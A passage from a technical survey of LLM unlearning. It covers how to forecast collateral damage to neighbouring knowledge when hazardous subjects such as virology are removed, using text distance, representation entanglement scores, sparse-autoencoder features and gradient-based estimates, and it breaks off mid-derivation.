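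For Llama with gradient ascent, the predicted ratio was typically off by about 0.09 on the reserved topic. If the predicted ratio is 0.54 and perplexity on the forget set will rise 5.20-fold, perplexity on the evaluation set should rise between 2.1- and 2.8-fold. This is accurate enough to decide which subjects to test first. But the forecast requires knowing how strongly the method will affect the forget set, and this effect differed more than twofold between Llama and Qwen at the same settings. A developer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how much forgetting to aim for.

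The forecasts also depend on earlier removals. Su and colleagues trained a separate regressor for each combination of model and method, using 90 forget sets they had already unlearned. Assessing a new forget set with a trained regressor takes little more computation than calculating the features, but someone who plans only one removal would save nothing. The researchers did not test whether a regressor trained on Llama would work on Qwen.

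### Which features matter

The strongest predictor of damage was the straight-line distance between the centroids of the forget set and the evaluation set. The further apart they were, the less damage there was on the evaluation set. Forget sets with long, similar passages tended to cause more damage. Features of the evaluation set alone were weaker predictors.

The individual weights are hard to interpret because many features measure nearly the same thing. For example, variation in passage length has a positive weight when counted in characters and a negative one when counted in words. The significance tests probably also overstate how certain the weights are, since the pairs reuse the same 100 forget sets.

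Unlike distance alone, the comparison features can also account for damage that runs mostly in one direction, as with the erased image concepts. For example, the average length of the evaluation passages divided by that of the forget passages changes when the two sets swap roles, so a regressor that uses this ratio can predict different damage in each direction.

### Two accounts of the ranking accuracy

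Su and colleagues score the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the pairs matches the true order exactly and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They report that the best regressor, tested with each topic left out in turn, reached 0.93 for gradient ascent, 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, and at least 0.51 for NPO.

They also tested whether the features of the centroids were enough on their own. For Llama, again with topics left out in turn, the rank correlations in this comparison were much lower:

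| Method | Centroid features only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The 0.93 could be Qwen's result, and 0.56 is above the minimum reported for NPO, so both are compatible with the other figures. But 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama contradicts a range of 0.86 to 0.90 that is supposed to include Llama, and the paper does not explain the difference.

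The share of variation explained fits the higher figures better. A forecast that explains 82% of the variation, as for Llama with gradient ascent, must have an ordinary correlation of at least 0.90 with the true values. A rank correlation of only 0.54 would be surprising, though it could occur if a few pairs with extreme damage accounted for most of the variation. Alternatively, the centroid comparison may average correlations from smaller groups of pairs, which would leave out the easy contrasts between near and distant topics.

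If predictions and outcomes both roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.9 means the forecast ranks two randomly chosen pairs correctly about 86% of the time. At 0.55, the figure is about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two columns of the centroid comparison should still be comparable with each other. They suggest that much of the useful information comes from distance, and that the other features improve the ranking for gradient ascent and NPO but not for UNDIAL.

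### How far the results apply to hazardous knowledge

Su and colleagues removed ordinary encyclopaedia topics, not hazardous ones, and did not test RMU, the method that caused the collapse in virology. They warn that methods that change a model's representations may cause different damage at the same distances. Apart from the questions they put to Llama, they measured only perplexity.

Discarding the passages that fitted no topic probably also made prediction easier, because it left mostly pairs of sets that were clearly about the same subject or clearly about different ones. A developer most needs a forecast for subjects that are related but distinct, such as general biology and virology.

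The experiment also does not show that text distance predicts the damage from data filtering. Gradient ascent, an unlearning method, changes parameters that may serve several subjects, while a model trained on filtered data can still learn a neighbouring subject from that subject's own texts. For instance, the protein models lost little performance on the virus families that stayed in their training data. Text distance may therefore predict damage less well for filtering than for unlearning.

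### Damage to questions with similar wording

Texts can also resemble each other in form without sharing a subject. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, used 150 questions and answers to make language models forget facts about ten famous people. They then compared the damage across three sets of questions that the models should still have been able to answer. For J. K. Rowling, one set might ask about Emma Watson, who is closely linked to her, and another about Mark Twain, who was also a writer. The third set copied the form of the forgotten questions but asked about unrelated people, as in "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

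To measure similarity of form, Chang and Lee first replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder. They then counted how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one question into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

The experiment counted questions as similar in form if their similarity was 0.75 or above. For example, "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" differ by two edits and have a similarity of about 0.9. The questions about linked people and people in the same profession all had a similarity of 0.4 or less to the forgotten questions, so the experiment separated form from these two kinds of relatedness.

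Chang and Lee adjusted each method so that all of them caused about the same amount of forgetting. They scored answers by averaging four measures, including word overlap with the correct answer and the probability the model gave it. The table shows what percentage of this score the models lost. IDK trains a model to answer "I don't know", and DPO trains it to prefer a refusal to the original answer.

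| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| IDK | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

The set with similar wording lost the most with every method. But the differences between sets were modest compared with the total damage, since every set lost at least 40% of its score. Much of the loss must have come from something all three sets shared, such as being short factual questions about people, or from general damage to the model.

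Chang and Lee repeated the experiment on the invented authors in *TOFU*, and the figures in the paper's appendix mostly show the opposite pattern. With gradient ascent, questions with similar wording lost 35% of their score and questions from the same domain lost 42%. Each set had only 34 questions, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The columns may also have been swapped.

In another test, gradient ascent cut scores by over 80% on similarly worded questions about companies, products and creative works, compared with 51% on those about people. If these figures are right, similar wording can lead to severe damage even when the subject is further away. But the appendix lists identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO in all the non-human categories, which suggests another copying error.

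Rewording the test questions did not remove the effect, which suggests that wording was not the only cause. With gradient ascent, scores fell by 56% on reworded versions of the similar questions and by 49% on reworded versions of the others. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" has the same form as the forgotten question about Rowling and asks for the same kind of fact, so unlearning may have damaged the models' ability to recall birth dates, however the question is worded. Using the same sentence pattern to ask for different kinds of facts could separate these two explanations.

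### Separating topic, wording and shared words

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, measured both kinds of closeness. They removed knowledge of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They graded other topics by their closeness to the disaster, starting with other facts about the same shuttle. They also wrote questions that shared only the form of the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, and questions that shared only a word, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, a part of the ocean floor. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent before and after three kinds of unlearning.

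| Questions | Original | Gradient Difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the shuttle | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Close topics | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| More distant topics | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Similar wording | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Shared words | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 |

All three methods did the most damage to the closest topic, which supports forecasts based on topic. Their effects on other questions varied. Gradient Difference harmed questions with similar wording more than those on close topics, while NPO did the reverse. RMU hardly affected either group, but it disrupted answers to questions containing the capitalized word "Challenger", whatever they were about. A forecast based on topic would probably miss this damage and rate questions about Challenger Deep as safe.

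RMU causes little damage partly because it removes the target knowledge only weakly. The altered model could no longer answer most direct questions about the disaster, but it could still name the disaster from a description.

The retain set also affects the comparison. These models had trained on retained questions about related topics, which gave those topics some protection, but not on questions chosen for similar wording or shared words. When Peleg and colleagues used a retain set that included all these kinds of questions, average accuracy after Gradient Difference rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original model's 51.1%. A forecast that compares only the forget set and the evaluation set would be the same for both retain sets, so it would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

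Chang and Lee also found that the right retain data can reduce the damage. When they included questions with similar wording in the retain set and trained on them in the ordinary way, scores on such questions fell by 47% on average, compared with about 61% when the retain set contained linked people or people in the same profession. Scores on the other two test sets stayed about the same.

### What a forecast from topic leaves out

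These results are stronger evidence against forecasting from topic alone than against forecasting from text. Before removal, a program can measure similarity of wording and shared words as easily as similarity of topic. Su and colleagues described form mainly by length and vocabulary, so adding a measure of sentence structure would be a simple improvement. Embeddings may already capture some of that structure, but a model that groups passages by meaning will tend to place Nelson Mandela's birth date far from J. K. Rowling's, even when the two sentences have the same structure.

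Wording may matter less when the forget set consists of documents. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) attributes the effect of similar wording to the question-and-answer format in which models unlearn facts about people. Research papers do not repeat one short sentence pattern, but they have a recognisable style. The research papers and Wikipedia text that Li and colleagues used for RMU differed in style and subject. Testing the unlearned model on astronomy papers and on encyclopaedia articles about viruses would show whether the damage depends on style or subject.

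Sometimes the damage has no obvious link to topic or wording. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), researchers tried to make models forget how to answer science questions by training them on random answers. The models still answered other science questions accurately, but started giving random answers when asked whether one sentence follows from another. The models' confidence before unlearning weakly predicted how far forgetting would spread, but confidence depends on the model as well as the text.

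Damage also depends on whether the model has learned the forget text. *Confess What You Know* (2026) applied gradient ascent to forget sets that mixed text a model had memorised with text it had never seen. The unseen text caused most of the damage to retained knowledge, even though there was nothing to remove. The same forget set could therefore damage two models very differently if their training data differed, but a forecast based only on the text would be the same for both. A developer could reduce this risk by measuring the model's loss on each forget document before unlearning and leaving out those the model does not appear to have learned.

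## Measuring overlap in a model's internal representations

The same two subjects can overlap more in one model than in another, and a developer can detect this only by measuring the model itself. The developer runs texts from both subjects through the model and compares their representations. This needs no gradients or further training, so it takes far less computation than a trial removal.

### From texts to clouds of points

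Wybitul and colleagues sampled test articles from two Wikipedia domains at a time and cut them into blocks of 1,024 tokens. For each block, they averaged the final layer's hidden states, which represent the individual tokens, and scaled the average to length 1. Each block became a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and each domain became a cloud of points.

The Variance Entanglement Score, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, compares the spread within the two clouds with the distance between their centres. Let $\phi_i$ be the representation of example $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ the means of the retain set $R$ and the forget set $S$, and $\mu$ the mean of all the examples together. The score is

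$$\text{VES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \lVert \phi_i - \mu_R \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \lVert \phi_j - \mu_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mu_R - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_S - \mu \rVert^2\right)}.$$

Suppose the representations have only one dimension, with forget points at 1 and 3 and retain points at 7 and 9. The two means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. Every point is 1 away from its set's mean, so the top of the fraction is 1 + 1 = 2. Both means are 3 away from the overall mean, so the bottom is ½(9 + 9) = 9, and the score is 2/9, or about 0.22. If the retain points move to 3 and 5, the two means are a third as far apart, so the bottom shrinks to 1 and the score rises to 2, nine times its earlier value.

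The score can fail badly because it locates each cloud only by its centre. If the forget points are −3 and 3 and the retain points are −1 and 1, the retain points lie in a gap between the forget points. But both means are 0, so the score is infinite, which would normally indicate that the clouds are thoroughly mixed.

### Two distances that also detect shape

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares individual points. It uses a similarity function called a kernel, usually

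$$k(x, y) = e^{-\lVert x - y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points more than a few multiples of $\sigma$ apart. Writing $\bar{k}$ for the average similarity over all pairs, including each point paired with itself,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(S, S) + \bar{k}(R, R) - 2\,\bar{k}(S, R).$$

If the two clouds coincide, points are as similar to the other set as to their own, and the result is 0.

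The 2-Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to coincide with the other. For two sets of $n$ points, it pairs them off in the way that makes the total movement smallest:

$$W_2^2 = \min_{\text{pairings}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - y_{\text{partner}(i)} \rVert^2.$$

In one dimension, the best pairing matches the smallest point with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. In a thousand dimensions the distance is hard to estimate from a limited sample. The sliced version therefore projects both clouds onto random lines, computes $W_2^2$ on each line and averages the results:

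$$SW_2^2 = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} W_2^2(u_l \cdot S,\; u_l \cdot R),$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_L$ are the directions of the lines. Wybitul and colleagues used 512 lines.

The table shows the measures for the three examples, with $\sigma = 1$. A higher Variance Entanglement Score means more entanglement, while a higher value of either distance means less.

| Forget points | Retain points | Variance Entanglement Score | MMD² | Wasserstein distance, squared |
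|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 0.22 | 1.14 | 36 |
| 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| −3, 3 | −1, 1 | infinite | 0.93 | 4 |

Both distances show that the clouds in the last row differ, but the MMD is nearly as large as in the first row, while the Wasserstein distance is the same as in the second.

MMD stops increasing once the clouds are much farther apart than the kernel's width. If the retain points in the first row moved to 107 and 109, MMD² would stay at 1.14, while the squared Wasserstein distance would rise from 36 to 11,236. The Wasserstein distance, however, depends on the scale of the representations. Doubling every number in them quadruples the squared distance but leaves the Variance Entanglement Score unchanged. To reduce these problems, Wybitul and colleagues scaled every point to length 1 and summed five kernels of different widths.

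### Forget sets at three levels of entanglement

Zhao and colleagues tested whether their score predicts how hard unlearning will be. They used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, three standard collections of small labelled pictures with 10, 100 and 200 categories respectively. They took each classifier's representation from just before the output layer.

The formula gives no way to construct a forget set with a given score, so the researchers ranked all training images by distance from the overall mean. They used the 3,000 furthest images as the low-entanglement forget set and took the medium and high sets from further down the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the three sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

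They judged each unlearned model by a "tug-of-war" score, which compares it with a reference model trained without the forget set:

$$\text{ToW} = (1 - \Delta_{\text{forget}})(1 - \Delta_{\text{retain}})(1 - \Delta_{\text{test}}).$$

Each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the two models, on the forget set, the retain set or new test images. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, averaged over at least three runs.

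| Method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Fine-tune (more training on the retain set) | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| L1-sparse (the same, with a penalty on large parameters) | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.836 |
| NegGrad (gradient ascent) | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent with a retain term) | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| SCRUB (diverge on the forget set, match elsewhere) | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
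| Influence unlearning (estimate the effect of deletion) | 0.928 | 0.890 | 0.744 |
| SalUn (random labels, selected parameters) | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random-label (random labels, all parameters) | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method did worse on the high-entanglement set than on the low one, and the same was true on the other two collections. On CIFAR-10, the two methods that train on random labels had the lowest scores at all three levels.

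A low tug-of-war score can result from excessive forgetting rather than collateral damage. After SalUn, accuracy on the high-entanglement forget set was only 40.7%, compared with 77.3% for the reference model. This explains nearly all of the low score, because accuracy on the retain set was still 99.97%. SalUn did more collateral damage on the low-entanglement set, where retain accuracy was 91.4%.

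The results for accuracy on new test images are also mixed. From the low to the high set, the drop in accuracy relative to the reference model grew from 6.6 to 11.4 points with Random-label and from 2.4 to 6.6 points with influence unlearning. With NegGrad and NegGrad+, the drop was largest for the medium set. The experiment is therefore better evidence that entanglement makes a reference model hard to imitate than that entanglement causes collateral damage.

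### What else differed between the forget sets

Another problem is that the original model, which had unlearned nothing, also scored worse on the high-entanglement set (top row of the table). It recognised every image in both sets, whereas the reference model recognised 95% of the low-entanglement set but only 77% of the high one. The original model's accuracy would therefore have to fall further on the high set to match the reference model's.

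The sets also differed in memorisation. Zhao and colleagues define an image's memorisation score as the probability that a model labels it correctly when trained on it, minus the probability when trained without it. The average score was 0.08 in the low set, 0.13 in the medium set and 0.39 in the high set. This is probably because a classifier places typical images far out towards their own category and ambiguous ones near the centre, where it has to learn their labels individually. Zhao and colleagues treat memorisation and entanglement as distinct, partly because each forget set contained images spanning the full range of memorisation scores. But the averages still differ, and the researchers found that memorisation makes unlearning harder for most methods.

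Another of their experiments suggests that memorisation may matter more than entanglement. The 3,000 least memorised CIFAR-10 images had a Variance Entanglement Score of 21,134, thirteen times that of the high-entanglement set, yet all eight methods got a better tug-of-war score on them. They should have been much harder to unlearn if the Variance Entanglement Score determined difficulty.

The names "low", "medium" and "high" are also misleading, because even the "high" set was much less entangled than a random one. If the forget set is 3,000 images chosen at random from CIFAR-10's 45,000 training images, the two means differ only by chance, and the formula gives a score of about 13,000.

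To check their score, Zhao and colleagues computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.052 to 0.028 between the low- and high-entanglement sets, as expected. On CIFAR-100, the entanglement score quadrupled but MMD was 0.0189 for all three sets, probably because the kernel was too narrow. If each image is similar only to itself under the kernel, the formula gives √(1/3,000 + 1/42,000) ≈ 0.0189 for any forget set of this size.

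A fairer test would match the forget sets on memorisation and on the reference model's accuracy. A test could also keep the data fixed and vary the model, as Wybitul and colleagues did.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies the same kinds of measure to language models. It adds a term to the unlearning objective that pushes the representations of forget text away from those of retained text. On a benchmark of news articles, this lowered the entanglement score from 92.2 to 11.1 without harming retained abilities. Separating the representations first, with no attempt at forgetting, also improved later unlearning by an unmodified method. This result is more informative than the lower score, which one would expect from a term designed to separate the representations.

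### Features that hazardous and ordinary biology share

A single score for two clouds gives no clue to what the subjects share. Researchers can look for shared features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into more recognisable parts. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $a$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from the list:

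$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak features to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$, which rewards accurate reconstruction of $h$ and penalises using many features at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, compared the features active on expert virology abstracts with those active on general biology papers, in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they counted the tokens on which it was active in each set, and they kept the features with the largest differences. They then filtered these by the ratio

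$$\frac{\text{total strength on hazardous text}}{\text{total strength on general biology text}}.$$

Features with a high ratio mostly concerned viruses, the spread of disease and biological threats. Features more active on the general papers concerned subjects such as anatomy and research methods. The features most common in both sets mainly concerned formatting and text structure and had little biological content.

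This suggests that the two subjects are fairly separable inside these models, and the unlearning results are consistent with that. Ashuach and colleagues trained Llama to stop using the hazardous features on hazardous text and to keep its representations of general biology unchanged. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%, a drop of about six questions. With RMU, the school and college score fell to 67.8%. However, the school and college test did not include introductory virology, the subject that RMU damaged most in the WMDP paper.

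The inspection of shared features covered only the ten most prominent in each group. Formatting features are active in almost any text, so they would top such a list whatever the subject. A feature for how proteins bind to cells would be rarer and could be missed even if both subjects depended on it. Two of Gemma's "hazardous" features had unexpected labels. One was labelled "flowers" but was also active on viral replication, and the other was labelled as relating to financial crises but was also active on poisoning and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues think either the autoencoder merged separate concepts or the automatic labels were incomplete.

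An earlier paper, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), found a hazardous question that depended on ordinary biology. The question, from WMDP, asks why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, and the answer involves selective pressure. The paper studied a feature of a small Gemma model that was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Setting the feature to zero changed nothing, but forcing it to a strongly negative value made the model confidently choose a wrong answer. The side-effect tests covered American history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they could not show whether the model had also become worse at explaining evolution.

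How researchers choose the features affects how much overlap they find. Farrell and colleagues selected groups of features by comparing hazardous papers with general Wikipedia text, which also selects features for any kind of biology. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) describes a search for features related to the word "biology". The search returned features for cellular functions and genetics, which the paper counts as core concepts of biosecurity risk. A developer who suppressed those features would target general biology.

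The measured overlap also depends on the threshold for calling a feature active. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, chose features that were common in hazardous biology text and nearly absent from safe biology text. They report that at most 19% of the features in their autoencoder were ever exactly zero. If any value above zero counted as active, almost every feature would appear shared, while a higher threshold would make the two subjects look largely separate.

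Protein models may also have features specific to hazards. *VFUSE* (2026) reports that individual features in RFdiffusion3, a protein design model, activate selectively on hazardous designs and indicate which parts of the protein are responsible for the hazard. The features also identified hazardous designs better than the raw activations did.

### When a subject has little training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure the entanglement of a single feature. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

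$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as identical ones. In the pentagon from the toy models of superposition, the greatest overlap is between features 144° apart, so each feature scores |cos 144°|, or about 0.81.

When a model fits $N$ features into fewer dimensions, $M$, some overlap is unavoidable. The highest score among the features is at least

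$$\sqrt{\frac{N - M}{(N - 1)M}}.$$

For 12 features in four dimensions, this is 0.43.

To test how scarce data affects the entanglement score, Li, Chen and colleagues trained tiny four-dimensional language models on sequences from three artificial sources, each with four patterns. One source supplied less data than the other two. When its data were very scarce, its patterns were more entangled than those from the other sources. As its share of the data grew, the score for its patterns fell sharply towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

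They then trained language models with about a billion parameters on clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% and kept the amount of clean text fixed. Nobody can list all the features of a model this size, so the researchers could not compute $E_i$. Instead, they trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to recognise toxic statements. On average, these were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate with 25% 4chan data than with none. Toxicity therefore became easier to detect inside the model, but a feature that is easy to detect can still overlap with others.

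Better evidence comes from shifting activations away from the toxic direction as the model generates text, to suppress toxicity. The table shows the output's toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, with the model's loss on ordinary web text in brackets.

| Suppression | No 4chan posts in training | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
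| Strong | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Weak suppression raised each model's loss by 0.03, but it reduced toxicity by 33 points in the model trained on 4chan posts and by only 5 in the clean model. Reducing the clean model's toxicity below 20 required strong suppression, which raised its loss by 0.28. The benefit of training on toxic data shrank once that data exceeded 10%.

If this carries over to hazardous knowledge, a filter that removes most of a subject could make the remainder harder to unlearn without damaging benign knowledge. That is a concern for developers who plan to filter first and unlearn afterwards. However, toxicity is a style found in text on any subject, and it may behave differently from knowledge of virology. The better trade-off could also come from a clearer direction to suppress, with no change in overlap.

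### Scoring one example at a time

EAGLE, a method from Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning*, gives every example in the forget set its own score. The program averages the token representations in each retained example, averages the results into a single retain vector, and computes the cosine similarity $\cos_i$ between this vector and each forget example. During unlearning, example $i$ gets the weight

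$$w_i = \frac{e^{k \exp(-\cos_i)}}{\sum_j e^{k \exp(-\cos_j)}},$$

where $k$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With $k = 1$ and two examples whose similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.38 and 0.62.

Examples that resemble the retain set get a smaller weight because a reference model would probably handle them well anyway, just as a person can complete a sentence they have never read after reading a paraphrase of it. Liu and colleagues combined the weights with a penalty against forgetting too much and tested the result on the invented authors in *TOFU*. With the best of four methods, a small model that had to forget 5% of these authors improved its match with the reference model from 0.09 to 0.79, on a scale up to 1, and its general usefulness rose slightly. With plain gradient ascent, the match stayed close to zero. These figures do not separate the effect of the weights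 from that of the penalty.

Liu and colleagues treat an example's similarity to the retain set as a sign that the model has memorised it less. In the image classifiers of Zhao and colleagues, however, the forget sets closer to the overall centre contained images that the models had memorised more. The difference may come from the type of model, but a developer should not assume either relationship holds for hazardous biology.

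Using a single average for the whole retain set can also miss overlap. If the retain set is mostly history and sport, a passage about viruses could be far from the average but very close to the few medical articles. Comparing each forget example with its nearest neighbours in the retain set would reveal this.

### Layer, scale and direction

All these measurements depend on which layer of the model the developer measures. Wybitul and colleagues measured the last of 16 layers, although RMU, one of the methods they tested, changed only layers 5 to 7. Ashuach and colleagues inspected layer 24 in Llama and layer 14 in Gemma, partly because features in later layers tend to be easier to interpret. Two subjects could be well separated at one layer and mixed at another. A developer should therefore check whether candidate forget sets rank the same at several layers, including those that the removal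 method will change.

Averaging over tokens can hide overlap. If a long article on vaccines has one paragraph on how a virus enters cells, its averaged representation will be close to those of other vaccine articles, even if that paragraph looks just like the forget set. Wording also affects measured entanglement. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, which uses a different score based on connections between facts, reframing a prompt about Harry Potter raised its score from 1.37 to 71.2.

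Wybitul and colleagues also warn that scores for different pairs of domains are not comparable, so they report only how each pair's score changes from one model to another. Part of the reason is that the Variance Entanglement Score depends on the spread within each domain, so a broad subject such as culture will score higher than a narrow one whose centre is equally far from biology. The score also grows with sample size. For two random samples of $n$ texts from the same domain, it is about $4n$, or 400 for samples of 100 and 4,000 for samples of 1,000. A developer can therefore use the score to compare two models on the same pair of domains, but not to decide whether virology is more entangled with medicine than hacking is with programming.

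The Variance Entanglement Score and both distances stay the same when the two domains swap places, so they cannot show dependence that runs mostly one way, as it appears to in the protein models. Counts of shared features can show this. Suppose virology uses 100 features and general biology uses 1,000, with 80 in common. The shared features make up 80% of virology's features but only 8% of general biology's. Suppressing all of virology's features would therefore affect at most 8% of general biology's, although the damage would also depend on how important those features are.

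## Forecasting damage from gradients and influence estimates

Overlap between representations suggests which subjects a removal could damage together, but not how severely. Gradients measure how fast the loss changes with each parameter, so a developer who knows how a removal method will change the parameters can use them to estimate how much the loss on a subject such as medicine will rise. This requires access to the model and a sample of text from each domain, but no trial removal.

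### One small step of forgetting

Let $f$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $r$ the gradient of the loss on the adjacent domain. If the parameters change by a small amount $\Delta$, each loss changes by about the dot product of its gradient with $\Delta$. Gradient ascent moves the parameters by $\Delta = sf$, where $s$ is the step size, so

$$\text{rise in forget loss} \approx s\lVert f \rVert^2, \qquad \text{rise in adjacent loss} \approx s\,(f \cdot r) = s\lVert f \rVert \lVert r \rVert \cos\varphi,$$

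where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, a step that erases virology also erases medicine. If they are at right angles, medicine stays the same.

Dividing the second rise by the first gives a forecast of the collateral damage ratio:

$$\rho \approx \frac{f \cdot r}{\lVert f \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose $f$ has length 2, $r$ has length 1 and the cosine is 0.5. The dot product is 1, so the forecast ratio is 1/4. If the developer removed the adjacent domain instead, the ratio would be 1, four times as high. Unlike the cosine alone, the forecast can therefore represent damage that occurs mostly in one direction.

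The developer can also remove from the step the part that lies along $r$:

$$\Delta = s\left(f - \frac{f \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r\right).$$

Gradient projection leaves the adjacent loss unchanged to first order, but the forget loss rises by only $s\lVert f \rVert^2(1 - \cos^2\varphi)$. At a cosine of 0.5, the step keeps 75% of the forgetting, and at 0.9 it keeps 19%.

The projected step is also shorter than the original. Rescaling it to the original length raises the two figures to 87% and 44%, or $\sin\varphi$ in general. No step of that length can forget more without raising the adjacent loss. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit in a slightly different form. Their unlearning algorithm checks the limit before every step and stops when the required forgetting exceeds it. The limit applies to one small step, so it does not by itself show how much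 damage a whole run must cause.

### Where the linear forecast fails

In a well-trained model, the gradient averaged over all retained data, which is the obvious choice for $r$, is close to zero because training stops making progress when the gradients of all the training data nearly cancel. If the forget set is 1% of the data and the gradients cancel exactly, the average retained gradient is $-f/99$. Using it as $r$ gives a forecast that forgetting virology will slightly *improve* the model's performance on everything else.

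For a tiny step, this is correct. For a larger one, the developer also needs the second-order term:

$$\text{change in retained loss} \approx s\,(f \cdot r) + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 f^\top H_r f.$$

Here $H_r$ is the Hessian, or curvature matrix, of the retained loss, which describes how each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Suppose $f$ has length 1, $f \cdot r$ is −0.01 and $f^\top H_r f$ is 2. A step of 0.005 lowers the retained loss by 0.000025, but a step of 0.5 raises it by 0.245 because the curvature term adds 0.25 and the gradient term subtracts only 0.005.

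*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same expansion for image generators. The linear term is small near the end of training, so keeping damage low requires small parameter changes or low curvature. Curvature can also cause damage under gradient projection. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) notes that the retained loss can still change through curvature after a constraint has removed the linear term. If the cosine between the forget and retain gradients is 0.9, a projected step must be 2.3 times as long as the original to achieve the same forgetting. If curvature is similar in both directions, it causes about five times as much damage.

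Averaging also hides damage to particular subjects. Suppose the medical gradient is (0.3, 0) and the history gradient is (−0.3, 0). Their average is zero, but a step in the direction (1, 0) makes the model worse at medicine and better at history. A developer should therefore compute a separate gradient for each domain worth protecting, preferably on text that was not in the training data. If a domain's gradient is small, the developer also needs the curvature of that domain's loss along $f$. A program can calculate this with as much computation as a few gradients take, without writing out the full matrix of second derivatives.

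Damage from curvature is more concentrated on close neighbours than damage from linear effects. In the linear regression with noisy data in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, the linear effects on a retained example cancel on average. The remaining extra loss grows with the square of the retained example's overlap with the deleted one, so an overlap of 0.9 adds nine times as much loss as an overlap of 0.3.

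Gradients also change as the model forgets. Chen, Niu and colleagues found that the dot product rose during unlearning of an image classifier. In the generative models of *UNO* (2025), the cosine between forget and retain gradients started at about 0.8 and fell. The measures and models differ, but in both cases a forecast made before the first step would have become less accurate as unlearning continued. Su and colleagues' gradient ascent runs changed the models so much that a linear forecast can't be expected to be accurate.

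### Estimating the effect of retraining

Data filtering involves no ascent steps, so forecasting its damage instead requires estimating what model training would have produced without the forget data. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, make this estimate from the finished model.

Suppose training reached a minimum of the average loss, where the gradient is zero. Let $H$ be the curvature matrix of that loss and $p$ the forget set's share of the data. Deleting the forget set takes away its contribution to the gradient, $pf$, so the remaining data push the parameters away from the old minimum. As the parameters move by $\delta$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$. The new minimum is where the two balance:

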